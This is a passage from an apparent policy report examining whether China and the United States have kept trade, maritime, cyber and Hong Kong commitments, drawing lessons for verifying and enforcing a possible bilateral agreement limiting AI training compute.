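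The shortfall broke a clear, binding promise, though China had real but partial excuses. Anyone could follow it in the monthly trade statistics. China's government does not concede that it broke the promise. The State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claims in a chapter heading that China "scrupulously honored" the agreement, and its next chapter accuses the United States of failing to meet its own obligations.

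### The rest of Phase One

China did better on the chapters that required it to change particular laws and regulations. It committed to wider access for American rice, beef, pork and poultry, reduced some limits on foreign ownership in finance, and licensed a few American financial firms. It had also agreed to extend drug patents when its officials caused unreasonable delays, and an amended patent law introduced these extensions in 2021.

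It is less clear how much these changes helped American companies. China IPR's *Regifting, Signaling, and Implementation* (2026) compares China's intellectual property promises in 2016 and 2020 with American complaints in 2026, and finds that the same subjects recur, including trade secrets, drug patents and trademarks registered in bad faith. China had addressed them repeatedly, but "not always through durable or verifiable reforms". Washington may have bargained more than once for the same concession.

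The ban on forced technology transfer was the hardest provision to judge. China had always denied forcing anyone to transfer technology, so the two governments had no agreed account of past conduct against which to measure improvement. A ban on secret AI projects would have the same weakness if it relied on complaints from companies.

The phase-one trade deal had no neutral body to settle disputes. If talks failed after 90 days, either side could take proportionate action of its own choosing. USTR opened an investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. In February 2026, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the investigation would continue and might lead to tariffs. China's commerce ministry responded by telling the United States to stop "shifting blame", according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation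 of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally* (2026).

One episode from the negotiations counts in China's favour. Greer said in May 2026 that the Americans had first sought a broader deal covering industrial subsidies, but the draft went to the top of the Chinese government and came back with so much crossed out that China was plainly not going to change (Li 2026, *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices*). If Beijing had thought agreements were worthless, it could have signed this one and ignored it too, so it seems to have refused because it took the commitment seriously.

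### Geneva, and the quarrel over export controls

The tariff war of 2025 produced a series of short truces. In Geneva in May 2025, the two governments cut their new tariffs for 90 days, the American rate from 145% to 30% and the Chinese rate from 125% to 10%. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The most damaging of these measures required licences to export certain rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons.

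Each side soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. On 30 May President Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" it, and American officials complained that China was still holding back rare earths. China's commerce ministry replied on 2 June that China had kept its word and that the United States had seriously undermined the agreement. It cited new American guidance against using Chinese AI chips, a halt to sales of chip-design software to China, and an announced plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

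The text of the joint statement supports the American charge better than the Chinese one, because China had promised something about its countermeasures and the United States had promised nothing about chips or visas. China could answer that its rare earth licence requirements covered exports to every country and so were not a measure against the United States, though it had introduced them in retaliation for American tariffs. The Chinese complaint is about good faith. The United States did not break the written terms by tightening export controls within days of agreeing to a tariff truce, but China had some reason to feel cheated.

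The same thing happened in the autumn. At the end of September 2025, during the extended truce, the US Commerce Department widened its export blacklist to cover companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much broader rare earth controls, which would have covered even foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Beijing blamed the new American restrictions, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

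### From Busan to Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause their trade dispute for a year. The United States suspended the wider blacklist and reduced its tariffs over fentanyl chemicals. China suspended its October controls and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals to American users, according to Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies*. China also agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

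Beijing had not confirmed the soybean figure when CSIS published *China’s Latest Soybean Purchase Agreement Falls Short of Replacing Lost U.S. Exports* (2025). Months later, Agri-Pulse, an American farm news service, noted that neither government had released an agreed text. CSIS also noted that the promised volumes were below what China used to buy, so the pledge was not very demanding.

American tariffs then changed for a reason unrelated to China. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). Trump lifted the tariffs imposed under that law and introduced a temporary 10% tariff on imports from all countries. In March USTR opened new investigations into excess industrial capacity and forced labour, covering China and many other economies.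 China responded with two investigations of American trade barriers, according to GMT8 Press' *Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responds to questions from reporters* (2026).

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans. *China to buy at least $17 billion in U.S. agricultural products annually* (Jackson and Williams, 2026) reports that all American farm exports to China, including soybeans, totaled only $8.4 billion in 2025. The White House also said that China would address American shortages of certain rare earths, but China did not mention this in its own summary, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

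The Washington summit in September added a coal pledge, according to a White House fact sheet cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *US China trade deal* (2026). The governments also agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Mint.

The table gives each pledge as the White House stated it, with the position in mid-November 2026.

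| Pledge by China | Deadline | Delivery to date |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans | End of 2025; later reports gave the end of February 2026 | Reached in January 2026 |
| Buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year | End of 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Near the 2026 target |
| Buy $17 billion of other farm goods a year | End of 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Unlikely to reach the 2026 target |
| Suspend the October 2025 rare earth controls | November 2025, for one year | Suspended on time |
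| License rare earth exports and relieve US shortages | None stated | Incomplete, according to US officials |
| Buy 10 million tonnes of coal a year | End of 2027 and 2028 | Not yet due |

### Soybeans and the missing text

Even the soybean pledge, which set a specific amount, left room for argument. China had bought at least 8 million tonnes in 2025 by the end of December, according to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2025). But only 659,000 tonnes of the Chinese orders had left port by 18 December, according to Agri-Pulse (2025). China had therefore met two-thirds of its pledge if signed contracts count, but only a small fraction if only shipments do.

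Hanrahan's *China Reaches 12 Million Ton US Soybean Purchase Pledge*, citing Reuters, reports that China reached its pledged 12 million tonnes of US soybean purchases in January. By then, reports gave the deadline as the end of February, although two officials had told Agri-Pulse in December that the deadline had not changed. Under the White House's original wording, China was a few weeks late. Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota, a farm state, said that a difference of a month or so would not matter much if China met its other targets.

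Two state companies, Sinograin and COFCO, made all of those purchases. China still had an extra 10% duty on American soybeans, which discouraged private importers, according to Ohio's Country Journal's *China soybean commitments are critical amid continued tariffs* (2026). So Beijing can meet a purchase target by ordering companies it owns to buy at prices private firms won't pay, which makes its failures on other targets harder to blame on market conditions.

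By November, US officials had concluded that China was keeping its soybean promise but not its promises on other farm goods, according to *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026), a farm newsletter that relayed a Financial Times report. The officials were also frustrated over rare earths. Chinese purchases of other American farm products were heading for a seven-year low, with no wheat or corn sales reported since the marketing year began. Greer pressed Vice Premier He Lifeng on these issues in a video call on 6 November.

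China said that month that further purchases depended on the tariff cuts agreed in September, and those cuts were still pending ten days later (Good, 2026, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*). China may have invented this condition after the fact, but the two governments had described the deal differently from the start. In May, the White House announced the $17 billion and did not mention tariffs, while China's commerce ministry announced mutual tariff cuts and gave no specifics (Fortune, 2026). Without an agreed text, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether China is waiting for tariff cuts it was promised in return for the purchases or is about to break an unconditional commitment.

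## How has the United States treated trade rulings against it?

China usually corrected the measures that WTO panels ruled against, though often late. The United States has lost many more cases, and for about twenty years it also complied with most rulings. Since December 2019 it has been able to stop a ruling from taking legal effect.

### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO dispute opens with consultations, which have a target of 60 days. If they fail, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, to set up a panel. The accused government can block the first request, but it can block the second only if every member agrees, according to iG's *EUA barram pedido do Brasil contra tarifaço na OMC* (2026). The WTO aims to go from complaint to final ruling in about a year, or fifteen months with an appeal, though complex cases take much longer.

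A panel's report becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. The Hinrich Foundation (2017), which studies trade, calls adoption virtually automatic, because only a unanimous vote against it, including the winning side's, could prevent it. Before adoption, either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt the report during an appeal.

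After the WTO adopts a ruling, the loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no more than fifteen months. If it doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to roughly the trade the winner is losing each year. The WTO cannot strike down a national law, so a government willing to accept the retaliation can keep breaking the rule.

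### The record before 2017

By March 2020 the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body had adopted rulings in 84 cases against the United States, including follow-up cases about compliance, according to IELP Blog's *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020). In 72 of them, or 85.7%, the judges found at least one violation. This is close to the average for all accused governments, which is high because few governments bring a case they expect to lose.

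These figures measure how often the United States broke the rules, not what it did afterwards. *World Trade Organization*, an August 2000 review by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the compliance rate at 75% in cases involving the United States, apparently counting other governments' compliance as well. The auditors also found that none of the changes the United States had made so far to comply had a major effect on its policy or commerce. Grimmett (2012) told Congress in *WTO Dispute Settlement* that the country had complied with many rulings but that 14 cases remained unimplemented or not fully resolved.

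The United States did sometimes comply even when it was expensive. In December 2003, with the European Union about to retaliate, President George W. Bush lifted his steel tariffs less than a month after the Appellate Body ruled against them. In 2004, Congress repealed a large tax break for exporters, but only after the EU had begun charging extra duties on American goods.

Brazil had a harder time with its complaint about American cotton subsidies, filed in 2002. It won in 2005, and Congress ended one of the subsidies the next year. In 2008 the Appellate Body agreed that the United States had still not complied, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, partly by suspending protection for American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers while continuing to subsidise its own. The dispute ended in 2014,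 after Congress changed the subsidies and the United States paid a final $300 million.

Antigua and Barbuda got much less out of its case on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. It accepted that the United States could defend its bans on moral grounds, but found that it had not shown that the bans applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. The United States did not change the law. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw the promise, which it said it had never meant to make, and it negotiated compensation with other members. Arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights. Antigua received final permission to do so in 2013 but had not used it a decade later.

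The two cases suggest that American compliance depends partly on how much the complaining country can hurt American companies by retaliating. Brazil could do them expensive damage, while Antigua, with fewer than 100,000 people, would mostly have hurt itself by taxing American imports. China would have at least as much leverage as Brazil.

Some rulings against the United States have been open for about 25 years. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) mentions the 269th addendum to the American status report on a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel, and the 244th addendum to the report on a 2000 ruling about music royalties. In both cases the administration again promised to confer with Congress. These delays have lasted about three times as long as the eight years China took to license American Express after losing the bank card case. The royalties case involves small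 sums, but another open ruling concerns the methods the United States uses to calculate anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. In 2019 an arbitrator valued the harm to China in that case at almost $3.6 billion a year.

All of these are open breaches. The United States reports on them regularly, and its partners know which laws it has failed to change. The breaches also show that Congress can leave a president unable to comply with an international ruling.

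### A court without judges

In May 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, complaining about decisions he had taken part in. The Trump administration began blocking all appointments in 2017, which any WTO member can do because appointments require consensus. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. The Biden administration kept the block in place, and *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States used it for the 100th time on 25 September 2026.

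American officials accuse the Appellate Body of judicial overreach. They say it invented obligations governments had never accepted, treated its past decisions as binding precedent, re-examined facts that panels had settled, and ignored its 90-day deadline. The WTO's rules do forbid judges to "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. USTR argues that overreach subjects Americans to rules Congress never approved. It particularly resents rulings that limited American anti-dumping duties, and the grievances also include the cotton ruling, according to St. James in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*.

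Other governments accepted part of this criticism. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a widely supported decision that would have restated the 90-day deadline, denied that past rulings were binding precedent and repeated the ban on adding obligations. The United States rejected it, saying that the Appellate Body had already ignored the same limits and nobody had explained why. That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't explain why every seat on the court should be empty. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that 130 WTO members support the request to fill the seats.

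It is debatable whether the United States is breaking a rule by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Under the WTO's dispute settlement agreement, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but appointments also require consensus, and a right to object means little if a member may never use it. Because the Appellate Body has no members, a government that loses before a panel can file an appeal that nobody will hear. The Dispute Settlement Body then never adopts the report, the compliance period never starts, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate.

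On 30 January 2026 a WTO panel ruled for China in its complaint about the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy tax credits, which gave a bonus to projects that used American-made parts. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed on 24 February, and the Dispute Settlement Body took the report off its agenda, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). The deadline therefore had no legal force. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, thinks the ruling exposes a contradiction in the debate over WTO reform, because the governments demanding stricter limits on other countries' subsidies have broken the existing ones. USTR replied that the rules are inadequate to deal with excess capacity,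 which is a complaint about China rather than a defence of the tax credits.

In 2023 a panel ruled against duties China had imposed in retaliation for American steel tariffs, and China also avoided the ruling by appealing to the empty court. But China has joined an interim arrangement whose members settle appeals among themselves through binding arbitration. By the end of 2023 it had 26 members, including the EU but not the United States, according to *Appeals after the Appellate Body*. The arrangement therefore doesn't cover China's disputes with the United States.

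The United States let an adverse ruling on Spanish olives take effect in 2021 instead of blocking it with an appeal to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. When it failed to comply fully, WTO members authorised the EU to retaliate, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. But the olive dispute was small, and a system that lets the losing party choose which rulings count offers little protection in larger disputes.

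### Who decides what counts as security?

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or be taken in a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments avoided asking a dispute panel to rule on who decides whether these conditions are met.

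In April 2019, a panel ruled for the first time on whether it could review a government's security claim. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory. Russia argued, and the United States agreed, that the panel had no power to review such a claim. The panel disagreed. It held that the words "which it considers" let a government decide what is necessary, within the limits of good faith, but that a panel can decide whether a war or emergency exists. It then ruled for Russia because relations with Ukraine had plainly been in an emergency since 2014.

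The United States did worse under the same approach. In 2018 President Donald Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports were ruining industries the armed forces depend on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In December 2022 panels ruled for all four, finding that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The Biden administration rejected the rulings, said it would not remove the tariffs in response, and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

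The United States' disagreement with the WTO's judges over security measures does not depend on which party is in power. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a US proposal to the other members, would let each government decide for itself both whether a security measure is necessary and whether one of the circumstances required to justify it exists. A WTO panel could only "note the invocation" of the security exception. The United States says it has held this view for more than 70 years. It argues that litigation over security measures is futile, because no government would or should be expected to withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security.

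The American reading has some basis in the text, since the words "which it considers" must have some effect. But if the phrase also covered the three headings, listing them would have had little point, because a government could call any tariff a response to an emergency and nobody could review the claim.

In December 2024, the Biden administration suggested a remedy for injured states, according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). They could bring a "non-violation" claim, which lets a government seek compensation for lost trade without proving that its partner broke a rule. The post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still accepts this idea, which the new proposal leaves out.

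### The new tariffs and the American courts

In February 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs, which covered almost every trading partner. The majority held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Overturns “Reciprocal” and “Trafficking” Tariffs Imposed Under IEEPA* (2026).

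The temporary 10% tariff that replaced them rested on a law that allows such a tariff for up to 150 days to deal with a balance-of-payments deficit. On 7 May the Court of International Trade ruled two to one that the new tariff was also unlawful, because the administration had cited trade and current account deficits instead. The judges blocked the tariff only for two companies and the state of Washington, and the government appealed, according to National Law Review's *US Tariff Update* (2026). About $166 billion collected under the first set of tariffs is subject to refund. In November the government was still contesting an order to repay every importer, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

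Dodge and Hochberg trust American institutions to make the United States keep a treaty. These judgments partly support that view, since judges twice ruled against a president on his main economic policy. But the judges were enforcing limits that Congress had set. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it barred private parties from challenging federal actions in court for breaking those agreements. American courts would help enforce an AI agreement only if Congress wrote its limits into domestic law.

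The administration has since turned to Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices that is harder to challenge. In July it imposed two tariffs on Brazilian goods, which total 37.5% where both apply. On 24 November it blocked Brazil's first request for a WTO panel, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). Brazil can ask again on 17 December and will almost certainly get its panel, but the United States could stall any ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

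The United States has not left the WTO, though it could lawfully do so with six months' notice. Greer, the trade representative, wrote in April in *Another Fish Story From the WTO* that the organisation "isn't a serious forum" (Greer 2026). The United States now makes trade policy through regional and bilateral deals and, where it thinks necessary, on its own. It also wants to loosen the rule that a member must offer all others the tariff it offers its most favoured partner. As a member, it can still bring complaints under rules that it refuses to let others fully enforce against it, and in that respect its conduct is harder to defend than withdrawal would be.

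### A security exception in an AI agreement

A trade treaty can still work with a broad security exception because most trade has little to do with security, but almost everything an AI agreement would restrict could have a military use. If each government could decide for itself when the exception applied, it could exceed a cap on training compute whenever it judged that its security required a larger model.

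A withdrawal clause also lets a state judge its own interests, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty. But a state that withdraws must give notice, and its withdrawal frees its partner from the treaty too. A state using a self-judged exception could exceed the cap at once, stay in the agreement and expect its partner to keep complying.

Such an exception would also undermine verification. If the United States or China turned inspectors away from a large classified project on the grounds that it was essential to national security, the inspectors could not check whether the project stayed within the exception.

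The United States might not demand this right. The INF Treaty and New START contained no comparable exception, and under both the United States let foreign inspectors into missile bases. Negotiators could leave the words "which it considers" out of an AI agreement. The American argument that litigation over security is futile is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on the wording of any treaty. A government that believes this argument would be unlikely to stop a training run on a panel's orders. China could make the same argument, and it already justifies its rare earth export controls on national security grounds.

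The 2019 ruling suggests a narrower exception. An AI agreement could let a state exceed the cap only in a specified emergency, such as proof that an outsider had built a more powerful model. A joint body would decide whether the emergency existed. The state would have to notify its partner before exceeding the cap, and the partner could then relax its own limit to the same extent, much as the Biden administration proposed to rebalance trade. Both states would have the same allowance, but a partner that needed a year to assemble the chips would gain little from permission to catch up.

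## Did China keep its promises on the South China Sea, cyber theft and Hong Kong?

On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping made two promises that China's critics often say it broke. He said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, and he and President Barack Obama said that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Both were political commitments at most. *China's Credibility Problem* (Defense One, 2019) lists both among China's broken promises, along with those on Hong Kong and the WTO.

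### What Xi said about the Spratlys

The Spratlys are a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei each claim all or some of them. From late 2013 China used dredged sand to turn seven reefs into artificial islands, and built runways on three of them: Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief.

Obama told reporters that he had raised the militarisation of disputed areas with Xi. Xi then said through an interpreter that China's construction did "not target or impact any country, and China does not intend to pursue militarization" (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015, The American Presidency Project). His Chinese phrase was 无意搞军事化, literally "no intention to engage in militarisation". Chinese often omits the subject of a sentence, which probably explains why *Xi to Obama* (2015), a Philippine newspaper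 report, has "there is no intention to militarize" instead.

In every version, Xi described what China intended at the time and did not say what it would do in future. He attached no condition, though Chinese officials later cited American naval patrols as a reason for defending the islands. International judges have sometimes held a government to a unilateral public statement, but only where the wording was clear and the speaker meant it to be binding.

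Still, Xi was answering another president's complaint in public, and he must have expected people to rely on what he said. Xinhua's headline, *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), was firmer than the interpreter's English (Nansha is the Chinese name for the Spratlys). Five months later the White House called the statement a pledge and asked Xi to extend it to the whole sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S.: No Militarization of S. China Sea*. When reporters asked about weapons on the islands, Chinese officials generally argued about what "militarisation" meant and didn't deny that Xi had made a promise.

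The two governments never wrote the promise down. It is not among the 49 items in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), or in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The ministry also left it out of its English account of the press conference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, the statement surprised many US officials, and its meaning was unclear.

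### What China built

The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has used commercial satellite images to track the construction since before Xi's visit. The table shows its main findings for the three largest bases.

| Date | What AMTI found |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Mounts for anti-aircraft guns and short-range defences against missiles: all four sites complete at Fiery Cross, two of four at Mischief, one of four armed at Subi |
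| March 2017 | Hangars for 24 combat aircraft on each reef, and hardened shelters with retractable roofs for missile launchers |
| June 2017 | Four more missile shelters at Fiery Cross, and four very large underground structures under construction on each reef |
| February to May 2018 | Truck-mounted jamming equipment at Mischief, and a military Y-8 aircraft at Subi |
| 2023 to 2025 | At least six new antenna arrays across the three reefs, a pair of large radar domes at Subi, and nine emplacements at Mischief that could hold rockets or artillery |

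China says this is all defensive. In June 2015, three months before Xi spoke, it said the construction would meet "the need of necessary military defense", as DW's *Beijing announces end to South China Sea land reclamation* (2015) reported. A foreign ministry spokesperson said much the same that October. In April 2018 a defence ministry spokesman claimed a sovereign right to keep a "necessary military garrison" on the islands, according to Zhang (2018), in *Ministry*. China also has armed neighbours. Vietnam reportedly put rocket launchers on some of its outposts in 2016, and it has greatly expanded its outposts since.

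The Diplomat's *New Weapons on China's Artificial Islands Don't Violate 'Non-Militarization'* (2016) argues from these statements that China had not broken its word as of December 2016. China had said both before and after Xi's visit that "necessary" defences did not count as militarisation, and the new guns could hit only aircraft flying almost overhead. AMTI's director, Gregory Poling, disagreed. DW's *China installs arms on disputed islands* reports that he told Reuters, "This is militarization," whatever China called it.

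The defence of China was reasonable in 2016, but it soon failed. It depended on the islands having no weapons that could reach far beyond them, and its examples of weapons that would upset the balance were long-range anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. In May 2018 the American broadcaster CNBC, citing US intelligence sources, reported that China had placed both kinds on all three reefs during exercises the month before. China's foreign ministry did not deny the report and said the deployment "targets no one", according to the Philippine Star's *China* (2018). The roughly 100 Filipino civilians and small garrison on Thitu Island, 12 nautical miles from Subi, could fairly say that such missiles had an "impact" on them.

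The sceptics also have some evidence that China's plans conflicted with Xi's statement from the start. AMTI (2017) reports that James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, predicted in early 2016 that China would finish its offensive and defensive facilities by late 2016 or early 2017, and he was nearly right. China is unlikely to have planned bases of that size in the few months after Xi's visit.

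Anyone with commercial satellite images could follow China's construction in the South China Sea, so the violation was not secret. The weapons are harder to track. In 2018, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) could not tell whether China had removed the missiles after the exercises or moved them into the shelters.

### The 2016 ruling

China's obligations under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea are much firmer. When China ratified the convention in 1996, it accepted that another member could take certain disputes to binding arbitration without China's consent. The Philippines did so in January 2013, a few months after it lost control of Scarborough Shoal, a rich fishing ground, to Chinese ships.

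On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled almost entirely for the Philippines. Chinese maps enclose most of the sea in a "nine-dash line", and the arbitrators held that China had no historic rights to resources inside it beyond what the convention gives every coastal state. They found that no feature in the Spratlys entitles its owner to a 200-nautical-mile economic zone, and that Mischief Reef lies on the Philippine continental shelf, so China had violated Philippine rights by building an airbase there. They also found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal, damaged coral reefs and sailed its patrol ships dangerously close to Philippine vessels. The arbitrators did not decide who owns any of the islands, because the convention doesn't deal with sovereignty over land.

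China refused to take part. It argued that the case was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, and in 2006 it had used an option in the convention to exclude disputes over boundaries, historic title and military activities. *中国坚持通过谈判解决中国与菲律宾在南海的有关争议*, a July 2016 policy paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also claims that the two countries had agreed to negotiate and calls the Philippine case an act of bad faith.

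These were serious arguments, and some lawyers outside China accepted parts of them. But under the convention, a tribunal decides disputes about its own jurisdiction. The arbitrators did so and held, awkwardly for Xi, that the exclusion for military activities did not cover the work on Mischief Reef, because China had insisted at the highest levels that the work was mainly civilian.

China calls the ruling null and void. In late 2016 its coast guard did what the ruling required and let Filipino fishermen return to the waters near Scarborough Shoal for the first time since 2012 (FPRI, 2016). But a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had just set the ruling aside and gone to Beijing to improve relations, so the access looks like a favour to him, and it did not last. China has since put a floating barrier across the entrance to the shoal and declared a nature reserve there. A Chinese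 map published in 2023 still showed the line, and China has kept adding to its base on Mischief Reef.

### Nicaragua v. United States

The United States tells China to obey the ruling but has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention itself. Chinese officials can cite a case from the 1980s in response.

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and backing the Contras, rebels trying to overthrow its government. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice of any change. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The court held the United States to its notice period and decided in November that it could hear the case. The United States withdrew from the case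 in January 1985 and later that year ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua reparations. That October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It never paid, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 under a new government that was on better terms with Washington.

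The two refusals are very similar. Both governments denied that the judges had jurisdiction and ignored the rulings against them. The United States at least argued its case on jurisdiction before leaving, and it openly ended its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. But its violations involved force against another state, and it used its veto to block enforcement. The American case is forty years old, while China is still defying the ruling against it, but Washington has never accepted that it was wrong. On this evidence, neither government is likely to obey an international panel that rules against it on a matter of security.

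### The cyber pledge

The hacking pledge, unlike the Spratly statement, had an agreed text. The Chinese outcome list and the White House fact sheet give it in almost identical words. Under the pledge, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

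The pledge did not cover most espionage. Earlier in 2015, US officials discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had taken the personal records of about 22 million people from a government personnel agency. The pledge would have allowed that theft, because it served intelligence rather than business, as well as American spying on the Chinese government. Even an intrusion into an aircraft manufacturer could be hard to classify, since the stolen plans might help an air force as well as a commercial rival.

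In a less noticed item in the Chinese list, both countries affirm that states "should not" misappropriate trade secrets for competitive advantage by any means. This is broader than the cyber pledge, which covers only cyber theft, but softer, because the cyber pledge says that neither government "will" do it. The difference in scope has mattered in at least one case. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. His approach to GE began in 2017, after the pledge. The case is some of the best evidence that Chinese state theft continued, since it was tested in court, but it may not have breached the cyber pledge because Xu worked mainly by cultivating an employee.

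Hacking did fall for a time. The American security company FireEye counted 60 network intrusions by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. The United States had indicted five Chinese military hackers in May 2014, and it was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some military hackers from selling stolen secrets on the side. The work may instead have passed to more skilled civilian spies whom FireEye detected less often, in which case hacking fell by less than its counts suggest.

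At the press conference Obama said the question was whether actions would follow words. Within weeks, the security company CrowdStrike reported Chinese intrusion attempts against American technology and drug companies. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain and other allies backed the charge. China called the accusation a fabrication, and no court has tried the two men.

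In December 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre in turn accused American intelligence of hacking two Chinese technology organisations and taking trade secrets. The centre published little evidence that outsiders could check. Even if the theft happened, it would break the pledge only if it was meant to help American companies.

The evidence against China is stronger, because several governments and private firms have reached similar conclusions. China probably broke its pledge on cyber theft after at least partly complying for a time. If so, it did this in secret, though the pledge was a political commitment and not a treaty. The 2015 deal set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue to review how each side answered requests for help, but it gave nobody the job of deciding whether a theft had breached the pledge.

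### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a better test of whether China keeps a binding promise. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty registered with the United Nations, Britain agreed to hand the territory over in 1997. China declared that for 50 years after the handover, Hong Kong would have its own courts, its existing freedoms, and a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence.

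On 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests, China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong, bypassing the city's own legislature. The law sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. It also set up a mainland security office that Hong Kong's authorities cannot control and allows mainland courts to try some cases.

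Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. In March 2021, after China had also rewritten Hong Kong's election rules, Britain said China was in "ongoing non-compliance". China replies that the declaration only set out China's own policies, that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997, and that national security is always a matter for the central government. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance.

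Britain has the better legal case. The declaration made the Hong Kong government responsible for public order, and in its seventh paragraph both governments "agree to implement" what comes before, which is hard to reconcile with China's claim that it promised Britain nothing. China is right that there was a gap in the law, since Hong Kong was supposed to pass its own security legislation and had failed to do so for 23 years. But Britain cannot take its case to the International Court of Justice without China's consent, because the declaration has no procedure for settling disputes. China broke the treaty openly after keeping much of it for two decades. Its argument that only Beijing can judge security matters is close to the one the United States makes about its steel tariffs.

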